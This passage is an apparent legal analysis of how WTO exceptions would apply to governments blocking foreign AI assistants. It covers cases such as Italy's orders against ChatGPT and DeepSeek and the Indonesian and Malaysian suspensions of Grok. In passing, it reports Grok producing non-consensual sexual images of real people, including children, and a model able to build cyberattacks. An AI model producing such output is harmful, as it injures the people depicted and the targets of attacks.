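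In practice, only Greenland benefited from the exemption. *Indigenous Interests and the Chapeau of Article XX* explains that the ban hurt Canadian Inuit by removing the distribution channel for their products. The Appellate Body faulted the EU for not making comparable efforts to help them use the exemption. *WTO Seals* (2014), a blog post on the ruling, calls this criticism hard to understand because the Canadian Inuit had preferred litigation to cooperation. The post argues that the EU could easily meet the Appellate Body's demand, and that the ruling as a whole requires a reasonable effort to prevent abuse, since no regulatory scheme is completely secure.

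An AI regulator could make the same mistake without writing an exemption. If A's officials spent six months helping the domestic company understand the test and repair its assistant, they should offer similar help to B's company. Even if B's company declined, A would have a record of the offer.

### Shrimp and sea turtles

*US–Shrimp* shows how a government can lose under the opening clause, repair its measure and then win. The dispute was about conservation, not morals, but the same clause applied. The United States had banned shrimp from countries whose fishing methods endangered sea turtles. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the United States basically accepted only small-scale fishing and trawling with "turtle excluder devices" similar to those it authorised at home, which let turtles escape from the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained.

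In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the United States for several reasons. The United States required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their circumstances. It had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not others. It even excluded shrimp caught by the approved methods if they came from the waters of an uncertified country, which was hard to reconcile with protecting turtles.

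The United States then revised its guidelines. A country could now qualify with a different programme if the programme was "comparable in effectiveness". American officials would explain a preliminary refusal, suggest how to correct the problem and consider further information. Shrimp caught with the device could enter even from an uncertified country. The United States also took part in talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

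Malaysia argued that this was not enough, because the United States was still imposing its own standard and had not concluded an agreement. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments in 2001. It reasoned that governments using the exceptions commonly make market access depend on standards they set themselves, and that requiring an agreement first would let any country in the talks veto the US measure. The United States only had to make comparable, good-faith efforts to negotiate with the different groups of countries.

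A may therefore set its own limit on dangerous answers, but it should not require a particular filter or training method, because the assistant is just as safe if B's company meets the limit in another way.

The duty to negotiate is less certain for AI. In *US–Gambling*, the Appellate Body held that talks with Antigua were not an alternative to the ban, but it was deciding whether the ban was necessary. Under the opening clause, the problem in the shrimp dispute was unequal effort to negotiate. If A negotiates a testing agreement with State C, A would be wise to make a comparable effort with B. But the American statute in the shrimp dispute had ordered negotiations, and sea turtles migrate through many countries' waters. A panel might expect less from a government whose AI law has no provision on negotiations.

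### Two successes in 48 attempts

Rangel, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted two successful exception defences, one for the revised shrimp measure and one, 17 years later, for American tuna-fishing rules that protected dolphins. Both disputes concerned conservation, and in both the United States succeeded after first losing and changing its measures.

Rangel's count covers 48 attempts to use an exception in rulings from 1995 to 2021. It counts each exception separately when a tribunal analysed several in one dispute, and leaves out cases in which the tribunal ultimately found no breach. Tribunals refused to consider the exception in eight attempts. Another nine failed because the measure did not fit the listed ground, and 17 because the measure was not sufficiently connected to its aim. Of the 14 that reached the opening clause, 12 failed there.

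Those 12 failures came from nine disputes. The gambling dispute is counted twice, for the original case and the compliance case, and an Indonesian dispute over food imports is counted three times. The Indonesian panel had skipped the earlier steps, and Rangel assumes "for simplicity" that Indonesia passed them. By his figures, defending governments lose about 91% of all WTO cases that reach a final ruling, which makes the 96% failure rate for the exceptions less remarkable.

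The clean energy ruling of January 2026, which the United States has appealed, brings the count to at least two in 49. Before that ruling, Rangel reported that no government relying on public morals under the GATT had ever failed at the first step, but the United States did in that dispute.

Rangel thinks the opening clause doesn't allow for how governments make laws. A legislature may have to accept an exemption to get a measure passed, or may owe special treatment to a minority. He also argues that the complaining government should have to prove discrimination.

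Rangel's objection has some force in the seal dispute, because the EU had a serious reason to protect Inuit communities. It helps A much less, because although exempting a domestic chatbot may have been politically necessary to pass the law, the exemption benefits the company that gains most from excluding its competitor.

### Bans by origin and bans by test result

If State A banned every assistant from State B, the ban would cover a State B assistant that refused every dangerous request, while an assistant from State C that answered a quarter of them could stay. The United States made the same mistake when it excluded shrimp caught by approved methods because of where it came from. A panel would very likely call the ban arbitrary if State A's aim was to stop chatbots from helping poisoners.

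A could defend a ban by origin more plausibly if B's law affected every assistant there. For instance, B might forbid its companies to add filters that refuse certain dangerous requests. That would be a relevant difference in conditions, and A could prove it by citing the law. But if one of B's companies passed the test anyway, for example by running a separate version abroad, A would have no good reason to exclude it. The proposal by Trager and colleagues to certify countries instead of companies would be easier to defend if it included a route for individual safe models, like the one the United States added for shrimp.

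A test result is a better basis for a ban because it measures the behaviour A objects to. Such a ban can still be disguised discrimination. A limit of 13% would apply equally to foreign and domestic models, but if A chose it after seeing the two scores, it would be hard to explain except as a way to spare the domestic company.

A can also discriminate through deadlines. It might give its own company a year to repair its assistant because an immediate block would be expensive, but block B's company at once. Similarly, in *US–Gasoline*, an early dispute over fuel standards, the United States had considered what immediate compliance would cost American refiners, but nothing showed that it had considered the cost to foreign ones. A can allow time for repairs, but it should give both companies the same time unless one assistant is clearly more dangerous.

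### Exemptions

An exemption for government use does not necessarily breach the opening clause, which concerns discrimination between countries. If A's police may use any assistant, foreign or domestic, to investigate poisonings, the exemption does not discriminate by origin. If only domestic assistants qualify, A needs a reason connected to its moral aim, and supporting local industry does not meet that requirement.

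A research exemption is more closely connected to the aim, because researchers need access to dangerous models to find and fix their faults. A should apply it to models from every country and define research narrowly. Without a narrow definition, a domestic company could call its 500,000 customers participants in a study, and A would have much the same problem the EU had with "subsistence". A limit on the number of users and a ban on commercial sales would prevent most of this abuse.

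Exemptions for allies are the hardest to defend. Brazil exempted its partners in MERCOSUR, a South American trade bloc, from its ban on retreaded tyres after a MERCOSUR tribunal ruled against the ban. The WTO's Appellate Body did not accept the tribunal's ruling as a justification, because the ruling had nothing to do with protecting health and the exemption worked against that aim, however slightly. If a legal obligation could not justify Brazil's exemption, a defence treaty with C could hardly justify A in exempting C's assistants.

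A could, however, accept C's safety tests in place of its own because it considers them reliable, not because C is an ally. To keep this fair, A should offer B the same terms and let companies from countries without an agreement take A's own test.

Blocking a foreign open-weight model may unintentionally exempt domestic copies of it. Suppose A blocks downloads of a model from B, but three companies in A have already copied it and sell tutoring apps that run on it. If A leaves the apps alone, people in A can still get answers from the same model through domestic companies. A might reply that those companies have added filters. If the apps pass the test, the filters make a real difference in safety, but A must then let B's company return with an equally effective filter. If A has never tested the apps, it has no evidence that they are safer.

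### State A's best replies

A could argue that it can hold a domestic company to account because its regulator can fine the company, question its staff and, if necessary, prosecute its directors, while B's company may have nobody in the country. This difference could matter to the aim of protecting public morals if it led to faster repairs or fewer dangerous answers. In this hypothetical case, it has led to neither. The domestic assistant still helps with 12% of dangerous requests, and A has not used its powers to change that.

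A stronger reply is that A's inspectors may have less access to the foreign company. They can visit the domestic company's offices, read its incident records and check whether the version they tested is the one customers use, but they may not be able to do this in B. The United States made a similar argument in *US–Gasoline*, that it could not practicably verify data from foreign refiners. The Appellate Body accepted that the difficulty was "doubtless real to some degree", but noted that the United States had not seriously tried to arrange cooperation with Venezuela and Brazil. A should therefore ask B's government and the company for access before relying on this argument. If they refuse, A has a much better reason to treat the foreign assistant more strictly.

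Even then, the difference in access would justify only different requirements for proof. A might require an independent laboratory to check the foreign company's records, or test its assistant more often. The difference in access would not justify tolerating known dangerous answers from the domestic assistant.

A could also cite the finding in *US–Gambling* that remote betting may need different rules from betting in person. That finding would help A if B complained that A let librarians answer questions about poisons, but it does not help A distinguish between two assistants that both answer users online.

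### One threshold for every model

A would have the best chance of satisfying the opening clause with one published limit for every model, such as the 2% in the invented AI Harms Act. To apply that limit evenly, A could add this procedure:

> The regulator shall test every AI assistant offered in the country by the same published method. If an assistant exceeds the limit, the regulator shall give the company its reasons and 30 days to pass a new test. It shall suspend the assistant if the company does not pass, and lift the suspension when the company passes.

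The regulator should publish the method and the limit but keep the exact requests secret from every company, so that none can train its assistant on them. The test should also be large enough to limit the effect of chance. An assistant whose true rate of helping with dangerous requests is 1.5% would fail a test of 200 requests almost 20% of the time, but a test of 2,000 only about 3% of the time.

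Foreign companies might still fail more often than domestic ones. That alone would not make the rule discriminatory, because A could point to the dangerous answers as the reason for each suspension. But A would need to check that the test did not favour domestic assistants for reasons unrelated to safety, such as by marking down a correct refusal because it was written in clumsy local language.

If B's company cuts its rate to 1% within the 30 days and the domestic company's rate stays at 12%, A has to admit the foreign assistant and suspend the domestic one.

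## Other exceptions, and the grounds governments have given for blocking AI

A government that does not want to suspend its own company's assistant may look beyond public morals to three other exceptions that could matter for AI. These cover protecting life and health, enforcing domestic law, and protecting essential security. The first two are subject to the same opening clause as public morals, so they would not solve State A's problem with its domestic assistant. The security exception has no such clause, but most AI bans would not meet its conditions.

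### Life and health

GATT Article XX(b) and GATS Article XIV(b) cover measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Brazil's tyre ban and France's asbestos ban were both defended on health grounds, so A can predict fairly well what a panel would examine. The panel would test the measure's design and necessity much as it does for public morals.

The main difference is that A must prove the risk. Help with weapons and encouragement of self-harm fit this exception easily. Sexual deepfakes fit only if A relies on the psychological harm to victims, and most deception does not fit.

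A health defence also needs a convincing link between the measure and the harm. In *China–Raw Materials* (2011), China argued that its limits on exports of coke and some other materials reduced pollution from making them. The panel was not persuaded that China had adopted the limits for that purpose, or that they contributed materially to it.

A government with good test results and few laws on the subject may still find the health exception easier to plead than the morals exception, because the health exception does not require it to prove what its society considers wrong. It can also plead both, and B would gain little by arguing that a nerve agent is a health problem and therefore not a moral one.

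### Enforcing privacy and safety laws

GATS Article XIV(c) covers measures necessary to secure compliance with domestic laws that are consistent with the GATS. Its examples include laws against deceptive practices, laws on the privacy of personal data, and laws on "safety". The equivalent for goods, GATT Article XX(d), also gives only examples, but they include neither privacy nor safety.

The government has to identify the law it is enforcing. In *Mexico–Soft Drinks* (2006), Mexico said that its tax on certain drinks was meant to make the United States comply with a North American trade agreement. The Appellate Body held that "laws or regulations" means the defending government's own legal rules, not another country's international obligations. So A could not defend its block as a way of enforcing promises B made at an AI summit, but it could pass a law with the same content and enforce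 that.

This would be a good defence for a state that already had an AI safety law. If the law required every assistant to refuse certain requests, A could point to the company's breach without having to show that the breach was immoral. But a law that applied only to foreign models would probably violate national treatment where A had opened the sector, and a government cannot justify a discriminatory order by citing an equally discriminatory law. In the invented case, A's regulator acted on a test result, and no one has identified a law that the company broke.

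Uneven enforcement can also defeat the defence. Argentina imposed stricter tax and financial rules on services from countries that did not share tax information. In 2015 a panel accepted that some of these rules were necessary to enforce Argentine law, but found that they failed under the opening clause because Argentina had also given favourable status to countries that had begun negotiations but shared no information. The Appellate Body later overturned the finding that Argentina had discriminated between like services, so Argentina did not need the exception. The panel's reasoning would still count against A because of the domestic assistant.

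### Essential security

GATT Article XXI(b) allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms and military supplies, or is taken in time of "war or other emergency in international relations". GATS Article XIV *bis* has a similar list for services. For decades, governments disagreed about whether a panel could review a government's use of these exceptions.

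In September 2016, Ukraine complained to the WTO about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia on their way from Ukraine to other countries. The resulting panel report, *Russia* (2019), was the first by a WTO tribunal to discuss the GATT security exception, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*. Russia argued that the panel had no power to review its use of the exception. The panel disagreed, and divided the exception into matters it would check and matters it would largely leave to Russia.

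A panel checks whether there was an emergency and whether the government acted during it. The panel in the Russian case said an emergency could be armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes between governments are not enough, but the conflict that began in 2014 plainly qualified.

A government decides for itself what its essential security interests are and what is necessary to protect them, but it must act in good faith. It must describe the interests clearly, and the measure must have a plausible connection to them. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more the government has to explain. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) calls this a "relatively lax standard", and Russia met it.

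The standard can still exclude some measures. In 2020, another panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break in relations with Qatar was an emergency. It also accepted rules that stopped a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a business that was pirating the broadcaster's sports channels.

### The American defeats of 2022

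In December 2022, panels ruled on complaints by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey about American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had argued that excess global production threatened industries its security depended on. Third World Network, a research organisation focused on developing countries, reports that the panels did not find that the tariffs had been "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The security exception therefore did not apply, and the panels did not have to decide whether the United States needed the tariffs.

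A second dispute concerned an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled with China as their origin. The United States introduced the rule after Beijing tightened its control over the territory. In August 2021 it told the WTO panel that the security exception was "self-judging" and that a panel could therefore never find that a government had used it wrongly.

The WTO panel held that the exception was "only partly self-judging". It read "which it considers" as applying to the need for the action, not to the listed situations. It found support in the records of a July 1947 drafting meeting, where a Dutch delegate worried that the exception might be "a very big loophole". The American delegate replied that a broader text "would permit anything under the sun". He said the drafters wanted to cover real security interests while preventing governments from using security as an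 excuse to protect their industries. The United States argued against this explanation before the panel 74 years later.

The panel accepted that the United States and other governments had serious concerns about Hong Kong, but it looked for something close to a breakdown in relations, did not find it, and concluded that the United States had not demonstrated an emergency (WTO, 2022). A US trade spokesman said that his government "does not intend to remove the marking requirement" (The Spokesman-Review). The United States appealed both sets of rulings, so none of them took effect.

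These rulings make A's block hard to justify. A and B are at peace, and a chatbot that answers 15% of dangerous requests does not create a crisis between them. It would be different if B's government had used the assistant to attack A's power grid. A model could also endanger many people without affecting relations between states, for example by helping a lone poisoner, but it would be hard to call that an emergency in international relations.

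A might instead rely on the provision for military supplies. It could probably use this provision to keep a foreign model out of its army's systems, but not to stop teenagers from using the model for homework. *The National Security Exception at the WTO* notes that governments in the disputes it examines have relied only on the emergency provision, so it offers little guidance on the scope of the military supplies provision.

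Both agreements also protect action a government takes to meet its duties under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* suggests that this exception could justify some sanctions over AI. The exception would help A most if the Security Council had ordered states to restrict a particular model.

The four defences compare as follows.

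| Defence | Threshold | Proof required | Discrimination check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public morals | Conduct that the society considers wrong | The moral standard, a ban designed to protect it, and necessity | Opening clause |
| Life and health | A risk to life or health | Qualified evidence of the risk, and necessity | Opening clause |
| Compliance with domestic law | A domestic law that is consistent with WTO rules | How the ban enforces that law, and necessity | Opening clause; the law itself must also be consistent with WTO rules |
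| Essential security | War, an international emergency, military supply or nuclear materials | That the situation exists, what interest is at stake, and a plausible link | No opening clause, but the government must act in good faith |

### What governments have blocked

Governments have given several reasons for restricting AI services. Some of the measures below apply to the public, and others only to government staff or contractors.

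| Measure | Date | Legal basis | Scope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | EU data protection law | Processing of data from people in Italy | Service returned on 28 April 2023 |
| Italy: DeepSeek | 30 January 2025 | EU data protection law | Processing of data from people in Italy | Authority opened an investigation |
| Indonesia: Grok | 10 January 2026 | Rules on prohibited online content | Public access | Conditional return on 1 February 2026 |
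| Malaysia: Grok | 11 January 2026 | Communications law | Public access | Access restored on 23 January 2026 |
| China: unapproved models | Since 15 August 2023 | Rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public | Continuing restrictions |
| Sweden: ChatGPT and Claude | 26 October 2026 | Internal information security policy | Staff computers in the prime minister's office and ministries | Staff directed to approved services |
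| US House chairmen: Chinese open-weight models | 20 November 2026 | None; a recommendation to Congress and the government | Federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | No ban has followed so far |

### Italy and privacy

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It did not order network operators to block ChatGPT, but OpenAI responded by closing the service there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the model. It also found that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

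On 11 April, the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make, including better notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The company made enough changes to return before the end of the month. Italy's best defence at the WTO would have been GATS Article XIV(c), because European data protection law applies to European companies too. The United States could have asked why Italy had not set these conditions before the service closed. But the restriction lasted only about four weeks, and Italy lifted it in return for specific changes.

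The case also had a moral side, because the Garante said that the lack of an age check exposed children to unsuitable answers. In February 2023, it had acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally vulnerable people. An authority with power only over data may use privacy law to address harms that its public would consider moral. In a trade dispute, Italy could plead both public morals and privacy, but its official record would be much stronger on privacy.

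The Chinese companies behind DeepSeek were less cooperative, telling the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante found their answers completely inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores. The privacy defence would be stronger here than for ChatGPT, because a regulator cannot easily agree on fixes with a company that denies being subject to the law.

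Neither order would help State A much if its only evidence was a test of whether the chatbot gives dangerous answers, because a chatbot can protect its users' data and still explain how to make poison.

### Grok and sexual images

The clearest case of blocking AI on moral grounds is the suspension of Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI. In early January 2026, users were asking it to make sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. Indonesia's communications ministry said it was blocking the service to protect women, children and the wider public, and called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. It cited a 2020 regulation that bars online services from carrying or spreading prohibited content.

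Malaysia's communications regulator restricted Grok the next day. It said it had sent notices to X and xAI earlier in the month, and that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. The regulator considered this inadequate because the danger came from how the tool worked. It said the restriction would last until the companies introduced effective safeguards, and lifted it after they did. The Philippines also blocked Grok for a few days that month.

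A government defending either suspension could show a widely shared standard, existing laws on indecent content and actual victims. Malaysia could add that it asked for fixes before restricting the service and lifted the restriction once they were made, which would help it argue that no less restrictive alternative would have worked. B's best argument in a similar case would be that the government could have blocked only the image tool. B might also ask whether other image generators, especially local ones, had produced similar pictures and stayed online.

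Both governments could also have invoked the exception for measures that secure compliance with domestic law. That might have been simpler, since they would only have had to identify the content rules and show that the suspension enforced them. The security exception would have been a poor choice, because neither country had anything like an emergency in its relations with the United States.

### China's approval rules

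China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that can influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must file details of its algorithms with the authorities. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent several kinds of banned content, including calls to overthrow the state. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have other agencies block it.

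China could plead public morals, public order and compliance with its own laws, and point out that domestic models must follow the content rules too. Its defence would probably be weakest on how officials apply the approval process. If domestic companies can obtain approval and equally compliant foreign ones cannot, neutral wording would not be enough to satisfy the opening clause. China would also have to show that it could not achieve the same control by reviewing foreign models. It failed a similar test when it tried to justify its limits on who could import books.

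The United States might struggle to bring that complaint, because American developers such as Anthropic themselves block users in China. It would need to show how the Chinese rules had affected a company that wanted to enter the market. China's action against resellers suggests that the government wants to limit access, but an American company that had been refused approval would be much stronger evidence.

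### None of the blocks was about alignment

None of these governments blocked a model because it behaved in ways its developer did not intend. Italy came closest when it found that ChatGPT gave false information about people, which OpenAI presumably did not intend. But the Garante treated the errors as a breach of the duty to keep personal data accurate, and it would have objected just as much if OpenAI had published false information deliberately.

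Grok presents almost the opposite problem. It did what its users asked, and the two governments objected to the images it produced. A model can be dangerous because it follows instructions very well. The governments did not need to know whether xAI had wanted this behaviour, because they could point to the images.

The American chairmen worry about a different kind of hidden behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee report warns that a model carries the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of the people who trained it. On this view, a Chinese model might be perfectly aligned with its developer's wishes and still be unacceptable to Americans. This concern is about whose instructions the model follows, so it fits a security defence more naturally than a moral one.

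A state that blocked a model for misalignment would therefore have no direct precedent among these measures.

### When the government is the customer

Sweden's block on ChatGPT and Claude applies only to government staff, so other residents can still use both services. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026) reports that the block covers the web browser versions that employees use.

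The government's reason was information security. According to Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), employees had been using the chatbots even though the government had no agreement with the providers to protect the information employees shared. The government redirects employees to Microsoft's Copilot, which it approved after a risk assessment and extra security measures. Dagens PS's *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026) adds that some staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through a platform the government built. It also reports similar blocks at the Swedish tax agency and the agency that runs state youth homes.

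Sweden objected to the terms on which its employees were sending information to the providers. It was not rejecting American AI, or even OpenAI's models in general, since Copilot comes from an American company and has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

A government has much more freedom when it chooses tools for its own staff. Under GATS Article XIII, the duties of market access, national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment do not apply to rules on services that a government buys for its own purposes. The GATT has a similar exclusion from national treatment for goods. A government that stays within these exclusions may not need to plead an exception.

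Some WTO Members have accepted further duties under the Agreement on Government Procurement, which opens specified public contracts to suppliers from the other participants. The United States takes part, as does Sweden through the EU, but China does not. The agreement has its own exceptions for security and for public morals, order and safety. Even a participant challenging an exclusion would first have to show that the other government had promised to open that contract.

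Limits on government use can also affect a domestic company. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that the defence secretary then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and that the Pentagon barred its staff from using Claude. In late March, a federal judge in California blocked the designation, and *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (Swift, 2026) reported in early April that federal workers were regaining access. Because Claude remained on sale to the American public throughout, and the dispute was between an American company and its own government, no other Member had an obvious trade complaint.

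### The American proposal goes further

The House chairmen's proposal includes a limit on government purchasing and a measure that could become a market ban. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists 12 recommendations, including one to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The part about contracts probably falls under procurement rules, at least if a contractor only has to avoid Chinese models in its government work. A rule requiring the contractor to remove those models from its whole business would be harder to describe as a condition of purchase. Earlier, in June 2025, members of both parties introduced a narrower bill to keep Chinese AI systems out of federal agencies, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

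Critical infrastructure is different because private companies own much of it. If Congress barred a private electricity company from using a Chinese model to manage its network, the ban would restrict an ordinary commercial customer. China could then bring the market access and discrimination claims discussed earlier, although the status of downloaded weights would still be unclear. The United States would need an exception to justify the ban.

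It would almost certainly choose security. The chairmen compare Chinese AI to the Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment that Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. They also report that an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Users can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

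This evidence supports some security measures better than others. Keeping a Chinese model out of a power company might prevent the model from mishandling the company's systems or data, but it would not stop a hacker from downloading the same model and using it to attack the company. The chairmen also cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a tool running on a DeepSeek model. If that is the danger, stronger defences at the banks would help more than restricting which chatbots their employees use.

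The political case for the proposal could make the legal defence harder. One recommendation is to build an American open-weight alternative, and the chairmen complain that American developers struggle to match Chinese prices. A panel could accept that these economic problems affect security and still question whether there is an international emergency. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen, said when the 2025 bill was introduced that "we are in a new Cold War". Such statements would be some evidence of tension, but the panel in the Hong Kong labelling dispute examined how governments were actually dealing with each other.

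### Why a state might choose security

The security exception is attractive to governments because once they prove an emergency, they have far less left to prove. They do not have to compare the ban with every reasonable alternative the complainant proposes, and the opening clause does not require them to justify favouring domestic companies. If country A were at war with country B, A could plausibly defend blocking B's AI assistant even if it still allowed the sale of an equally unsafe domestic one.

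The security exception also lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. According to *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, no panel has explained how that right affects a panel's review of the rest of the defence. A government that kept everything secret might still fail to show a plausible link, but it could withhold details of a specific weakness in its power grid.

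A government that invokes security can discourage the other side from going to a panel. China asked for consultations in December 2022 over American limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The dispute had not reached a panel when Jaffe (2026) wrote *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, though he calls the legality of such controls "a surprisingly close call". He suggests that governments have long avoided examining each other's rights too closely when security is involved. A government with its own security measures has reason to avoid winning a ruling that others could use against them.

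This advantage comes with risks. Accusing B of threatening A's essential security is much more serious than accusing it of failing to control a chatbot company, and B may respond by restricting A's services on the same ground. Other countries can also copy A's argument to exclude A's AI companies as foreign threats, and A would then have trouble objecting.

Unlike the other exceptions, the security exception is also all or nothing. The American defences in the steel and labelling disputes failed because the panels found no emergency, so the strength of the security concerns made no difference. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* made a fairly hopeful case in 2021 that the exception could cover some AI sanctions, but it also reported other scholars' view that Australia's exclusion of Huawei from its 5G networks was "unjustifiable under the WTO". The 2022 rulings give more support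 to the sceptics, at least where relations between the countries are bad but short of an emergency.

Invoking the security exception can also make the safety problem harder to solve. Malaysia told Grok's owner what it wanted fixed and restored access within two weeks. But if country A objects that a company from country B answers to a hostile government, the company cannot resolve that objection by adding a filter, so it has little reason to spend money on making its assistant safer for users in A.

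A could plead both defences, but its reasons would need to be consistent. An order that applies to any assistant that helps people kill, wherever its developer operates, supports a moral defence. If ministers tell parliament that the real danger is B's nationality, they may strengthen the security claim but give B evidence that the moral standard was an afterthought. Morals and health are the better defences for a state at peace whose main evidence is a set of dangerous answers, although to use them it will have to deal with its own company's assistant.

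## Who would judge the ban, and what follows if the state loses

If State A keeps the block and leaves its own company's assistant on sale, State B can take the case to the WTO and might well win. But the ruling could arrive long after the company has replaced the assistant, and A may be able to stop the ruling from taking effect.

### How long a case takes

B would first ask for consultations, and could normally ask for a panel 60 days later. A can refuse B's first request for a panel but not the second. In November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on American import duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The panel in B's case would normally have three members, none of them from A or B.

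The Cato Institute, a US think tank, notes that the dispute rules give a panel nine months from its creation to circulate a report. Panels routinely take longer. The law firm White & Case put the average at 13 months for panels created in 2010 and almost 20 months for those created in 2013. China's complaint about the clean energy credits took 22 months from the request for consultations to the panel report.

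A government that resists can add years after that. *US–Gambling* took almost five years from Antigua's first request to the decision on retaliation (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025).

| Stage of *US–Gambling* | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | March to July 2003 | 4 months |
| Panel | July 2003 to November 2004 | 16 months |
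| Appeal and adoption | November 2004 to April 2005 | 5 months |
| Time allowed for compliance | April 2005 to April 2006 | 12 months |
| Dispute over compliance | April 2006 to March 2007 | 12 months |
| Dispute over retaliation | March to December 2007 | 9 months |

At the pace of the clean energy case, a complaint filed in September 2025 about the DeepSeek models that CAISI had just tested would lead to a panel report in July 2027. Few AI assistants would still be the same product by then. B should therefore challenge the order along with the law and the test behind it, so that the case still matters after the company changes its assistant.

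A also risks little by delaying. A WTO ruling applies only to a government's future conduct, so A would not have to pay for sales that a foreign company had already lost. A could block the assistant for two years, lose the case, lift the block and owe nothing. If it lifted the block earlier, B might drop the case. Naidu notes that China withdrew its claims about an American tax credit for clean vehicles in October 2025, days after the credit ended, because it no longer needed findings.

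B's company may get a faster answer from A's own courts. GATS Article VI requires governments to give service suppliers a way to get administrative decisions reviewed promptly. The court would probably apply A's law rather than the GATS, but it could still overturn an order that had no proper reasons. In March 2026, an American judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic within weeks.

### An appeal that nobody can hear

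The Dispute Settlement Body normally adopts a panel report within 60 days, unless a party appeals or every Member opposes adoption. Adoption must wait until any appeal is over, and because all seven seats on the Appellate Body are empty, an appeal now blocks it indefinitely. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

On 24 February 2026, the United States appealed a panel report on its clean energy subsidies to the non-functional Appellate Body. The panel had backed China and recommended that the United States withdraw its clean energy bonus by 1 October, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The chair took adoption of the report off that day's agenda, according to the WTO meeting summary in SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States blocked, for the 95th time,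 a proposal from 130 governments to start filling the Appellate Body's empty seats (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

By 24 November 2026 the count had reached 102, and 132 governments supported the proposal. The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that are not in the agreements, and it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO summary of the November meeting.

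Other governments also use the gap. Naidu counts more than 30 panel reports that governments have appealed into the void, and developing countries filed more than half of those appeals. The EU and Indonesia both appealed the same report on steel duties in November 2025. The EU said it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to use arbitration instead.

Naidu thinks there is a credible legal argument that a government acts in bad faith when it appeals to a body it has disabled. No tribunal has decided the point. Unless A were the United States, the argument would not help B much, because A may well be one of the 132 governments asking for the Appellate Body to be restored.

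### Which two states are in dispute

Some Members have agreed on a substitute for the missing appeal in disputes among themselves. Under the 2020 Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten hear the appeal and issue a binding award. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, the arrangement grew to 62 Members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil, Australia and Malaysia among the participants. The United States, India, South Korea and Indonesia have not joined.

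The complaints in this table are invented, but most concern measures or proposals described earlier.

| Complaint | Who belongs to the arrangement | If the losing state appeals |
|---|---|---|
| China against Italy over DeepSeek | Both | Arbitrators give a binding award |
| Japan against China over an unapproved Japanese model | Both | Arbitrators give a binding award |
| United States against Malaysia over Grok | Malaysia | The report has no effect unless both agree on arbitration |
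| United States against Indonesia over Grok | Neither | The report has no effect unless both agree on arbitration |
| China against the United States over a ban on Chinese models in power companies | China | The report has no effect unless both agree on arbitration |

A medium-sized country in the arrangement therefore takes a greater legal risk when it blocks a Chinese model than when it blocks an American one. Oddly, American AI companies have less protection at the WTO because of their own government's policy.

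A case can take years to reach a binding award, and the award does not guarantee compliance. In February 2022 the EU complained about Chinese court orders in patent cases, and the arbitrators gave their award in July 2025, as JD Supra reports. The first award under the arrangement concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries, and by 2025 another panel was considering whether Colombia had complied, according to IELP Blog's *Some MPIA Updates* (2025).

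### How two losing governments responded

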